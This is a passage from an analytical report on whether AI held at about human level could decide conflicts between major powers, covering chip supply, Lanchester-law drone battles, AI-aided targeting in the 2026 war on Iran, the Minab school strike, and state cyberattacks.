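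This contrast weakens Arbel and Tokson's argument if there is a ceiling. Models would soon be equally good, and rivals would then compete largely over advanced chips, which depend on the kind of manufacturing that is hard to copy. Arbel and Tokson themselves say that policymakers may be right to seek a lasting lead in chip design, lithography, data centres and power generation.

A lead in chips could therefore last for years, even though leads in model quality have lasted only months. If chips are scarce, the lead might also reinforce itself, as in RAND's economic model, where a richer leader buys more hardware. But the American lead is not secure. Washington loosened and tightened its export controls within a year, and Huawei and other Chinese companies are developing their own chips. China also dominates the supply of critical minerals that Nvidia needs, as the Council on Foreign Relations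 points out, and could retaliate by cutting exports.

This competition could still be tense without a finish line. Arbel and Tokson warn of a security dilemma, in which each country sees the other's defensive investment as a threat and responds with more of its own. A state under a ceiling could still see a rival's new data centres and decide it had to build as many.

### Having AI and using it well

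A country can own a great deal of AI and use it badly. The Council on Foreign Relations treats the spread of AI through an economy as fairly independent of the ability to develop it. It cites a Microsoft report that ranked the United States only 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025, far below Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms, 27 per cent did not yet use AI and only 7 per cent used it significantly. The firms mentioned a lack of skills more often than any other obstacle.

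Poor use can cancel out a large lead in compute. A state with five times as many chips as its rival gets no more useful work done than its rival if four-fifths of its AI workers are idle or doing something useless. Elbaum says access to the best models gives an army an edge only once it has integrated, tested and deployed them throughout its forces. He wants the Pentagon to get new models before the public does, and to adapt them to military work much faster. Under a ceiling there would be few better models to get early, so more would depend on how quickly the armed forces could adapt the ones they had.

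AI close to the ceiling might make adoption easier, since a system that can do most cognitive work could also train staff and rewrite old software. But it couldn't grant itself access to secret files or make a cautious general trust it. Differences in adoption would also be hard for a rival to judge. Satellites can photograph another country's data centres, but a government would need good spies to find out how well that country's army was using its AI.

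## Could AI of about human level decide a war between major powers?

AI of about human level could probably decide a conventional war between two major powers if only one of them had it, and had it for long enough to rebuild its forces around it. If both had it, the result would depend more on factories, numbers and how well each army used its AI. Much of the reasoning for this comes from *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND report that divides warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence.

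ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* reports on work whose premise is that AI removes human brainpower as a bottleneck in war. This doesn't require superintelligence. A headquarters can read only so many reports and an air force can train only so many pilots, and enough AI systems that merely matched skilled people would lift both limits.

The reasoning fits a war in which both sides have human-level AI. In the contest between hiding and finding, for example, one side's AI tries to fool the other's. The conclusion that victory may go to whoever reorganises best, rather than whoever has the cleverest algorithm, also makes most sense if both sides have good algorithms. If only one side had human-level AI, each contest could turn out differently.

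### Three hundred jets against 950 drones

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of excellent, expensive weapons, such as the F-35 fighter, which costs about $80 million. Burdette and colleagues think that AI weakens the case for this approach. An aircraft without a pilot needs no ejection seat or life support, and an air force can store it for years like a missile.

Their main example pits 300 superb autonomous fighter jets against 950 cheaper drones. Each jet destroys enemies nine times as fast as each drone does, yet the drones win. The calculation uses the square law that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester devised around the time of the First World War. If *J* is the number of jets, *D* the number of drones and *q* the jets' advantage in killing speed, then

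- drones are lost at a rate proportional to *qJ*
- jets are lost at a rate proportional to *D*

It follows that *qJ*² − *D*² stays constant throughout the battle, so the jets win if *qJ*² is larger than *D*² at the start. Each side's numbers are squared because an extra drone adds to its side's fire and also gives the enemy one more target to destroy. Here the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

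The jets lose by a thin margin, and would win if they killed just over ten times as fast as the drones instead of nine. More generally, *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) points out that an army outnumbered two to one must be more than four times as effective to win. At exactly four times, the two sides destroy each other.

The figure of nine comes from 1945, when Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had roughly a ninefold advantage in quality over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to cancel that advantage. Burdette and colleagues treat nine to one as about the largest quality advantage a side can achieve over a sophisticated opponent.

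The side that relies on numbers may no longer have to spend more in total, as it usually did in the past. ScienceBlog reports an estimate that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones would cost as much as 202 crewed fighters, and each fighter would have to be more than 22 times (4.7 squared) as effective as a drone for the fighters to win.

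Real prices may be less favourable. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, a study of how fighter costs grow, also finds that autonomous aircraft could be cheaper than crewed ones, but warns about their cost. Live in the Future, a technology site, describes an American plan to buy 30 premium drones for $1 billion. If all the money went on aircraft, each would cost about $33 million. The price of one F-35 would then buy only 2.4 drones, which would lose to a fighter nine times as effective.

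### When numbers stop helping

The square law assumes that everyone on both sides can fight at once. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) applies the square law to direct fire, in which each side aims at targets it can see. For hand-to-hand fighting and for indirect fire, such as shelling an area, it uses linear laws, in which strength equals effectiveness times numbers, rather than numbers squared. In a narrow pass, extra swordsmen have to wait behind the front rank. Under shelling, a larger force offers more targets, which cancels part of the benefit of having more guns.

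This reverses the result of the drone battle. The jets' strength becomes 9 × 300 = 2,700 against the drones' 950, and the jets win easily. They can also win under the square law if they catch the drones in separate groups.

| Version of the battle | Winner | Survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, all 950 drones together | Drones | 304 |
| Square law, drones arrive in two groups of 475 | Jets | 200 |
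| Square law, jets 12 times as effective | Jets | 122 |
| Linear law | Jets | 194 |

The second row suggests that a state needs good coordination as well as many drones, and AI could provide that coordination. Analysts at the Hoover Institution think cheap drones break the old rule of massing forces at one decisive point, because they can strike precisely on several fronts at once. Massed fire is still an advantage under the square law, but long-range drones could deliver it by launching from scattered places and converging on one target.

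Range can matter more than numbers or accuracy. In the battles simulated in *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026), an attacking swarm becomes as effective as a swarm 10 to 100 times its size when the range of the defenders' weapons falls below a threshold. That threshold probably depends on how far the attackers try to stay from the defenders. A bigger swarm of short-range drones may therefore be useless against an enemy that can fire from farther away. The numbers apply only to the simulated scenario, but they show how a modest technical edge could suddenly become a large military one.

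Saturating a defence can help the attacker just as suddenly. The US Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* pairs Lanchester's laws with the American naval officer Wayne Hughes's salvo equations, which describe exchanges of missiles. If a ship can shoot down 100 drones and 110 arrive together, ten get through, so sending 120 instead doubles the number of hits.

Neither Lanchester's model nor the drone example includes reinforcements, and a war between major powers might last years. Each side's rate of production would then matter more than the size of its initial fleet. If AI and robots ran the factories, a leader with more of both could replace its losses faster, but China currently has more robots and a much larger drone industry than the United States. If both sides have AI, a long war probably favours whichever country can manufacture more.

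### Hiding against finding

Burdette and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist, and perhaps thicken, because armies can use AI to hide as well as to search. AI can read satellite images, radar returns and intercepted radio traffic much faster than human analysts, which ought to make armies easier to find. But the hiding side could use what Burdette and colleagues call "fog of war machines", software that directs swarms of decoys, generates fake radio traffic, moves troops when no satellite is overhead, and sometimes reveals a real unit to add to the confusion. AI could run such deceptions all the time, whereas past ones, such as the phantom armies before D-Day, often depended on talented amateurs.

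Suppose an army has 100 missile launchers and 1,000 decoys, and the enemy's AI identifies nine out of ten of each correctly. Its list of targets will contain 90 launchers and 100 decoys. If the army adds 9,000 more decoys, the list will contain 90 launchers and 1,000 decoys, so more than nine strikes in ten will be wasted. But an attacker with enough cheap drones might hit everything on the list, so decoys protect an army only as long as they cost less to make than the enemy spends destroying them.

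Burdette and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect confusion. Combining data from many sensors is "NP-hard", meaning nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a commander needs only a good enough answer to the present case, not a perfect answer to every case. They argue more persuasively that even a superintelligent AI can't analyse information it doesn't have.

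Observers of the war in Ukraine disagree about how visible armies have become. *The Illusion of Transparency* rejects the claim that drones have made the battlefield transparent, and notes that the Italian air-power theorist Giulio Douhet predicted an end to hiding more than a century ago. New America's *The Future of Deception in War* (2025) argues that masses of precision weapons, guided by military and commercial sensors, have made deception harder. Both could be right, since it may be hard to hide a tank near the front but still easy to hide its purpose.

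If both sides have good AI, it probably helps the hider more than the finder, which makes a surprise attack that destroys most of an enemy's forces less likely. If only one side has it, that side's AI will face decoys that people must plan by hand, while its own forces become much harder to track. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* recognised both uses in 2021, describing AI as excellent at finding things in clutter but also possible to fool.

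### Who gives the orders?

Armies have squads, platoons and battalions largely because no human commander could give separate orders to 10,000 soldiers. A podcast guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez compares this to team sports, which usually have about five to a dozen players a side. People couldn't coordinate a football match with 100 players on each team and 50 balls, but AI perhaps could.

Burdette and colleagues expect armies to keep "mission command", in which senior leaders set the objectives and local units decide how to achieve them. They don't expect one AI to command everything, or swarms to command themselves. AI would make both levels more capable, but headquarters and the unit at the front would each still know things that the other didn't. Jamming would also make central control harder, because a distant AI can't direct drones that it can't contact.

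The advantage therefore goes to the side that can trust its units to act on their own. This might favour the United States, whose forces already teach mission command. A centralised army could catch up by putting the same AI in every unit, if its leaders were willing to let the AI make decisions. If only one side had the AI, its units could adapt to a new situation in minutes, while the enemy's staff was still working out what had happened.

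### Cyber offence against defence

Attackers have an advantage in cyberspace today because they need only one flaw in millions of lines of code, while defenders have to protect all of it. Burdette and colleagues think AI could shift the balance towards defence by writing software with far fewer flaws. But an army's AI would also become a target. An enemy that took over the AI guarding a network would have access to everything on the network.

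Most armed forces run old software, and replacing it will take years. A state that gets good AI first could search its rival's old code for flaws before the rival repairs it. The first few years could therefore be dangerous, particularly for a rival without comparable AI to find flaws in its own code, though cyber defence may gain in the long run.

### Both sides in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the largest test so far of drones used in mass. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukraine was using about 9,000 drones a day in December 2025, and that its roughly 500 manufacturers could make up to 200,000 FPV ("first-person view") drones a month, which pilots steer using the drone's own camera. Small Wars Journal (2026) gives a price of about $1,200 for each of these drones. At that price, the money for one F-35 would buy 67,000 of them, about a week's supply at Ukraine's rate of use.

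These numbers haven't produced a quick victory for either side. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, attributed this partly to imitation. Many drone parts are commercial products that anyone can buy, so the enemy can soon copy a successful idea. Russia quickly copied Ukraine's improvised attack drones. Ukraine couldn't fully match Russia's purpose-built military drones, because those drones used technology that was harder to obtain. An army may therefore keep a lead in sophisticated weapons for longer than in cheap ones.

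Copying has since sped up. By 2025, New America described learning on both sides as still accelerating. In August 2026, four and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion, the military historian James Lacey wrote in *Humanity's Last Order* that Ukraine was trying to turn over as much of its war as possible to AI.

Ukraine is poor evidence about AI of human level, however, because most of the drones that CNAS described had human pilots and weren't networked with one another. The swarms used there have been small, and nobody has yet seen a battle like the one in RAND's example. According to Military Machine, an officer told the *Wall Street Journal* in early 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used swarms more than a hundred times in about a year. It usually sent three drones at once, though tests had involved up to 25. In November 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* still described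 swarming weapons as not fully mature.

A war between the United States and China would probably involve ships and aircraft spread across much of the western Pacific. Aviation Week points out that physics limits how far small attack drones can fly and how much damage they can do. The larger robotic aircraft that could cross such distances are neither cheap nor easy to mass-produce. Drones inflict heavy losses on troops advancing across fields in eastern Ukraine, but that doesn't mean they could stop a fleet 1,000 kilometres out at sea.

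### Could speed and mass win quickly?

Lacey thinks human-level AI will be decisive. He expects AI to control military operations completely in the crucial early battles of wars after 2030, and predicts that any country that insists on human supervision will lose. His evidence includes Maven, a targeting system that the United States used in its 2026 war on Iran. Can Kasapoglu of the Hudson Institute draws a similar lesson from Ukraine. He argues that the advantage will go to forces that can detect, decide and strike faster than the enemy can respond, and that buying drones won't be enough.

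Lacey also sees little practical difference between how an advanced AGI and a superintelligence would fight. If he is right, a ceiling that banned only superintelligence would leave most of AI's military value in place. But the AGI he describes improves itself in months, then days and finally minutes. An effective ceiling would prevent most of that self-improvement, so his argument doesn't show that AI held at about human level would win a war.

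The supply of fuel and ammunition also limits how much an army gains from faster decisions. Suppose an army needs one day to plan an attack and three days to move its supplies. AI that plans in minutes cuts the total from four days to about three. AI that also runs the logistics, choosing routes and predicting which engines will fail, might halve the moving time and bring the total down to about a day and a half. An army that could attack more than twice as often would be very dangerous even if each attack was no cleverer than before, but it would also use up its shells more than twice as fast.

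Supply is one of the main reasons to doubt a quick win. According to a Pentagon notice quoted by Live in the Future, the United States "lacks the inventory and the doctrine" to use cheap robots in coordinated masses. The Pentagon hopes for 1,000 robotic aircraft to fly alongside its crewed fighters, but DroneXL reports that one candidate, Anduril's Fury, made its first AI-controlled flight only in October 2025. If building 1,000 took five years, a six-month lead would be enough time to build 100. Peter Layton, of the Griffith Asia Institute in Australia, describes the view that a long war would favour China because American industry couldn't replace military losses quickly, and the American lead in technology would shrink as the fighting went on.

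An army can install new software much faster than factories can build new aircraft. DroneXL describes drones already in production that can be upgraded to fight as a swarm. A state that has stockpiled 100,000 suitable drones might therefore make them much more effective within weeks of developing better AI. A six-month lead in AI could be militarily useful to such a state, though its rival might notice the stockpile.

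Armies also have to trust the software enough to use it. Steckler (2026) argues in a Carnegie Endowment paper that trust will determine how widely the American military uses AI. He recommends more testing, minimum standards and meaningful human authority over the use of force. Lacey would presumably think that requiring such authority leads to defeat. But an AI that fires quickly at decoys or at its own side isn't an advantage, and commanders can learn how often it does this only through testing. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) at RAND likewise conclude in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that the Pentagon must keep changing its culture to become more agile.

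### If only one side had human-level AI

A decisive result is most plausible if one side has a monopoly on AI, because it could then have both better weapons and more of them. Under the square law, a force nine times as effective as an equally large enemy destroys it and loses about 6 per cent of its own strength. If it also has twice the numbers, it loses less than 2 per cent. The advantage might be greater than nine to one, since we can't infer from the jet fighter's record how well an army with AI would do against an army without it.

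Frelinger and Mueller (2026), two of RAND's seven authors, propose a strategy for surviving such a lead, called "AGI Rideout". The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons, instead of staking everything on getting AGI first. They take the danger of aggression by an AI leader seriously, but their plan makes sense only if a country that is behind can hold out long enough to respond. It would have a better chance if it already had large stocks of missiles and well-hidden forces.

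Neither the United States nor China is likely to hold a monopoly on human-level AI for long. RAND (2026) describes using AI throughout the Chinese military as a top priority for Xi Jinping and part of a plan to match or surpass American forces by mid-century. The best Chinese models are months behind the American ones, while a large new fleet of autonomous weapons would take years to build. A ceiling on AI capability would shorten any monopoly further, because the follower would be chasing a fixed target.

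If both sides have comparable AI, the evidence supports only a useful edge for one major power over another. The same forces might let either power coerce weaker states, because a government that loses machines instead of soldiers has less to fear from starting a war. To dominate a major rival below the nuclear level, one side would need far more AI and far more factories, or a few years in which its rival couldn't use AI well. Either situation is possible even if AI stays below superintelligence.

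Even then, winning the conventional war would not give the winner a strategic monopoly. The loser could still threaten to use its nuclear weapons, so the winner would have to limit its demands unless AI could also find and disable those weapons.

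## What did AI-aided targeting achieve in the 2026 war on Iran?

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and American officers used AI to help decide what to bomb. Iran was much weaker and had no nuclear weapons, so the war is a test of what present-day AI adds to an existing advantage. AI seems to have made American targeting much faster and less dependent on large staffs. But nine months later Iran's government was still in power, peace talks had stalled and the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

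### From sensor data to a proposed strike

The Americans planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017, when American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The satellite company Maxar has estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from its satellites, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

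A target passes through the system in roughly six steps:

1. Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other data on one map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts check the labels.
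3. A language model lets staff question the data in plain English and helps them rank targets by importance.
4. Maven compares the aircraft and missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and recommends some of them.
5. An officer chooses one and orders the strike.
6. Maven processes reports of the damage and produces a new list of targets.

The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that legal advisers also review targets before a senior commander, usually a three-star officer, approves them. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said in March that humans would always make the final decision to shoot. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* points out that it remains unclear how closely humans supervised the AI in Iran.

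The Pentagon was using Anthropic's Claude as its language model at the start of the war. It has since moved to replace Claude because Anthropic refused to allow the model's use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

Much of Maven's value comes from saving clerical work. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the gathering, the same analysts could do about 33 times as much analysis. CSIS also cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a fraction of that saving would be very large.

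Maven correctly identified about 60 per cent of objects, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Military Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. Even at 60 per cent, it would have been useful for searching footage that nobody had time to watch, provided that someone checked what it found.

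### Thirteen thousand targets

American officials published running totals of targets struck throughout the campaign. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The Washington Post gives 5,500 by 11 March. The White House reported over 9,000 by 25 March, according to Dawn's *'Operation Epic Fury has been a resounding military triumph', claims White House* (2026). CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 by 6 April, the 38th day, and the White House gave the same total two days later.

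| Period | Targets struck by the end | Average per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 to 11 March | 5,500 | about 410 |
| 12 to 25 March | 9,000 | 250 |
| 26 March to 6 April | 13,000 | about 330 |

Most of these totals are minimums, so the averages are rough. The number of targets also depends on whether a base with ten buildings counts as one target or ten.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, but doesn't explain the comparison. The claim is hard to reconcile with the Iraq war. The U.S. Air Force's *'Shock air forces' hit Iraq* (2003) records nearly 1,000 strike sorties on 21 March 2003, before Maven existed. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft, which may attack several targets or share one with other aircraft, so the two figures aren't equivalent, but they suggest that a well-prepared air force could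 attack on a similar scale without AI.

A tenfold gain is more believable as a measure of how fast targeting staff can work. CSIS quotes an anonymous official who credits computer vision with a tenfold gain in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold gain. RUSI thinks that the United States had never before in its modern history carried out precision strikes at such a rate, and that AI seems to have made this possible.

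### How much of this was due to AI?

The daily averages suggest that the American strikes owed a lot to preparation. The Americans hit the most targets on the first day, when they could work through a list they already had. The Washington Post reports that American and Israeli staff had spent thousands of hours identifying sites, many of them from Israeli intelligence, and that the United States had been planning for a possible war with Iran for decades. Maven helped with this planning by suggesting targets, giving their coordinates and ranking them. But with weeks or months to prepare, a large enough human staff could probably have done much of the same work.

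AI probably made more difference once the fighting had begun. In IANS's *13,000 strikes, 13 US troops killed in war with Iran*, Caine says more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time. That is over 100 a day. A missile launcher may drive away while staff are copying its position from one computer to another, so speed matters much more for such a target than for a fixed headquarters.

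An analyst quoted in Information Matters' *AI and Modern Wars* (2026) says the coordinated opening attack would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. But killing a leader requires knowing where he will be, and even excellent software can't work that out without information from spies, intercepted calls or cameras.

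The rest of the campaign depended on control of the air. American forces used cyber and space attacks to weaken Iran's air defences and command systems, and bombed about 1,500 air defence targets. They flew more than 10,000 missions and lost 13 service members in 38 days. Even if Iran had been the only side with Maven, the United States would almost certainly have won the air war.

### What Iran lost and what it kept

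The bombing achieved a great deal militarily. It killed Khamenei and many of Iran's other leaders. CENTCOM counts more than 155 Iranian vessels damaged or destroyed, and the White House said in late March that Iranian missile and drone attacks had fallen by 90 per cent. After less than 40 days, the U.S. Department of War announced in *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* that the operation had helped accomplish all of President Trump's goals.

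The political results were much poorer. Max Boot notes in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons* (Council on Foreign Relations) that the campaign neither toppled the regime nor secured its stockpile of nearly 1,000 pounds of enriched uranium. Ali Khamenei is dead, but Mojtaba Khamenei has replaced him as supreme leader (The Irish Times, *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue*, 2026). Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a global energy crisis. It could keep firing Shahed drones under heavy bombing because they are small, easy to hide and quick to launch. Even a 90 per cent fall can leave enough attacks to keep tankers out of a narrow strait.

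The two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war. In November, days of Iranian talks with Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). By 7 December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described the talks as stalled. The United States was blockading Iranian ports, Iran was claiming control of the strait, and British maritime officials had recorded five attacks on tankers in the region in three days. The fighting was much less intense than in March.

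This falls short even of the power to coerce weaker states, which is only the second of the four grades of advantage. A leader with that power should get its way with Iran, which has no nuclear weapons and no great power fighting beside it. Critics summarised in Small Wars Journal blame American strategy. One argues that the political objective kept shifting and that the United States used up its leverage before obtaining any verified concessions from Iran. Better targeting software would not have solved either problem.

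### Missiles ran out before targets did

AI can find targets faster than factories can make missiles to hit them. Boot reports that the United States fired more than 850 Tomahawk cruise missiles and that the Army used up all its Precision Strike Missiles. American and allied forces also fired more than 1,700 Patriot interceptors in the first 16 days. Each Patriot costs $3.4 million, as much as 97 Shahed drones. Boot expects replenishing U.S. stocks to take years, and cites experts who think the United States could run out of key munitions within a week in a war with China.

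The United States could continue bombing because it didn't need its scarcest missiles for most targets. Even if each of 850 Tomahawks had hit a different target, they would have hit under 7 per cent of all targets. Aircraft presumably dropped cheaper, shorter-range bombs on many of the others after Iran's air defences had been weakened. Against a country whose defences still worked, a much larger share of the strikes would require long-range missiles.

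A faster targeting system makes such a shortage come sooner. An army with 3,000 long-range missiles can strike for a month if it finds 100 suitable targets a day and fires one missile at each. If AI raises that to 1,000 targets a day and the army fires at all of them, the missiles last three days. Firing that quickly makes sense if three days of strikes cripple the enemy, but otherwise the army runs out of long-range missiles while the enemy can still fight.

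### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab while parents were arriving to pick up their children. Sources differ on how many people died.

| Source of the count | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Airwars, a London-based group that monitors conflicts | 157 to 168 |
| Iranian state media, as cited by the Associated Press | 168 |
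| Iranian state media, as cited by The Washington Post | at least 175 |
| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 168 children and 14 adults |

The Airwars count is the best supported because the group identified 157 of the dead individually. They include 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A senators' letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) cites a reported total of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children.

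The Minab school building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard naval base next door, but satellite images show that it had been walled off since 2015. An American analyst identified it as a school as early as seven years before the strike, an official told the Associated Press, but this never properly reached the staff who prepared targets. A separate surveillance tool also detected the changes to the site, but The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that this finding never reached the target database.

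CNN's Zachary Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that databases flagged intelligence about possible targets as severely out of date, but that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

AI's part in the school strike is much less clear. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the arms control writer Michael Klare (2026) says the school was on an AI-generated target list that people did not supervise adequately, but he also says it is unclear whether AI played a role. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site hadn't already been on an older list. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) thought human error was the likely cause, as did Reed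 Albergotti's sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). RUSI agrees that the mistake was human, but considers it almost certain that AI tools helped track or model the target or choose the weapon.

Old data, a lost correction and ignored warnings are enough to explain the strike without any mistake by an AI. AI may still have contributed by making it possible to attack faster than people could check targets. Suppose that one in a hundred entries on a target list is wrong. An air force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one wrong building a day, and one that strikes 1,000 will hit ten, unless it also checks ten times as many entries. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon office responsible for protecting civilians, and a former member of its staff told the Associated Press that the cut stopped its work on updating the lists of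 schools, hospitals and other sites that American forces must not hit.

Many people worked on targets at the same time, and some targets had been on file for years, so the number of strikes per day is little guide to how long anyone spent on the school. The defence analyst John Arquilla calculates in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that 500 strikes a day leave just under three minutes to consider each target, but this assumes that a single team looked at them one after another. His broader worry that people under pressure defer to whatever the software recommends is more convincing.

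Much of this account comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon has been slow to publish its own. An investigating officer submitted a report to CENTCOM in April, but Congress still hadn't received it in July. *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon intended to withhold it until after the November elections. Trump said in the summer that he didn't think the United States had carried out the strike.

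### Another failure of air power?

Arquilla sees the war as one more failure of strategic bombing, or bombing an enemy's homeland to make its government give in. American bombers flattened North Korean cities, and the Korean War ended in a draw. They dropped more tonnage on North Vietnam than had fallen on Nazi Germany, and the United States still lost. Arquilla thinks that Air Force generals hope AI will finally make such bombing work, and that the war on Iran shows it won't.

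He is much more enthusiastic about AI on the battlefield itself. In a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small force with AI-run reconnaissance soundly defeated a far larger one with human-run reconnaissance. He also admires Ukraine's use of AI to steer drones through the last part of an attack, when Russian jamming cuts off the operator.

Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, predicts in Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) that people will remember the air campaign as the first large combat operation that AI really drove and made much more productive. His company sells Maven, but officers and outside analysts also describe a large gain in speed. Cooper said that AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days, and people familiar with Maven told The Washington Post that it had reduced Iran's ability to strike back.

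Both can be right, because Arquilla judges the bombing by what Iran conceded, while Sankar judges it by how quickly the Americans found and hit their targets. Arquilla's history also partly weakens his case against AI. If bombing rarely makes governments surrender, with or without AI, its failure to do so in Iran is weak evidence about how good the AI was. The failure does show that a large gain in speed wasn't enough to overcome the usual limits of bombing.

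### What would change against an equal?

Iran could do little to disrupt American targeting, but it did try to attack computers the United States relies on. Small Wars Journal reports Iranian strikes on three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon's cloud hosts Maven, according to RUSI, though neither source connects Maven with those three sites. China could aim far more missiles at data centres, and could also jam communications and attack satellites. Maven combines 179 sources of data and would be less useful if it lost half of them.

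A military equal would also have its own targeting system. RUSI notes that China, Russia, Ukraine and Britain are all using AI to modernise their targeting. American ships and air bases would face the same fast, constant search that Iranian launchers faced, and each side would use decoys and camouflage to mislead the other's software. The United States could not count on flying thousands of missions over enemy territory with few losses, so its campaign against Iran is poor evidence that it could also carry out 13,000 strikes on China.

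AI-aided targeting would probably save staff time in other wars too, because an army can use AI to combine data and sort images whether or not it controls the air. A ban on superintelligence would still allow this kind of AI, so both sides could have it. In a war between two such armies, faster targeting would matter most in the first few days, while each side still had its prepared list of targets and enough long-range missiles to strike them.

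## Could an edge in hacking, codebreaking and intelligence disable a rival?

A state with far better hackers than its rival could probably cause blackouts, close ports and delay an army. Past cyberattacks suggest that a major power would recover within days or months, so the attacker would have to follow up with something else. A secret lead in codebreaking could last longer, because the victim might not notice it. AI below superintelligence is already improving both skills.

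### What would a decisive cyberattack need?

Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate in 2025 that AGI might suddenly give one state a "decisive wonder weapon". According to The Washington Times (2025), his example was AI so good at exploiting flaws in enemy defences that it allowed a "splendid first cyber strike" that left the victim unable to retaliate with cyberattacks. The victim would still have its army and, unless the attack also reached its nuclear command systems, its nuclear weapons.

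An attacker would need access to many critical systems at once, because a country that loses one port can use another. The damage would have to last long enough for the attacker to exploit it. The attacker would also have to protect its own power grid, banks and army, since the victim may already have hacked into them.

Getting into many systems at once is especially hard because an attacker can't fully test its access without risking discovery, and a routine software update may remove that access. If each of 20 attacks has an independent 90 per cent chance of working, the chance that all 20 work is only 12 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it is 82 per cent. AI could therefore make a large difference by keeping many existing intrusions working, which now takes skilled people. Even at 90 per cent, though, an average of 18 attacks would work, which might cause enough chaos to serve the attacker's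 purposes.

### What have past cyberattacks achieved?

Four of the best-known attacks by states did real damage, but each fell well short of disabling a country.

| Attack | Damage | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, against Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz (discovered in 2010) | Destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges | Iran replaced them within months |
| Russian attack on Ukraine's power grid (2015) | Cut off about 230,000 customers | Engineers restored power within hours |
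| NotPetya, Russian malware aimed at Ukraine (2017) | Cost companies worldwide about $10 billion | It spread out of control and hit Russian companies too |
| Russian attack on the satellite company Viasat (2022) | Disabled tens of thousands of modems as Russia invaded Ukraine | Ukraine kept fighting, using other communications |

To disable a rival, an attacker would need the precision of Stuxnet, which reached only one important target, on something like the scale of NotPetya, which reached thousands of organisations that its makers couldn't choose. AI might help by adapting an attack to each target.

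These cases may understate what is possible, because states have good reason to save their best attacks for a major war. Defense One (2026) describes Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government that, according to American officials, has spent years infiltrating critical infrastructure in the United States. Officials have long feared that China could sabotage the ports, railways and airports the American military uses to send troops overseas. Delaying those troops by two weeks might decide a short war over Taiwan, though it wouldn't disable the United States.

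### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with exceptional hacking ability. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic thought it too dangerous for general release, so it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software first. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this "differential access" and urges governments to treat such models as a national security risk.

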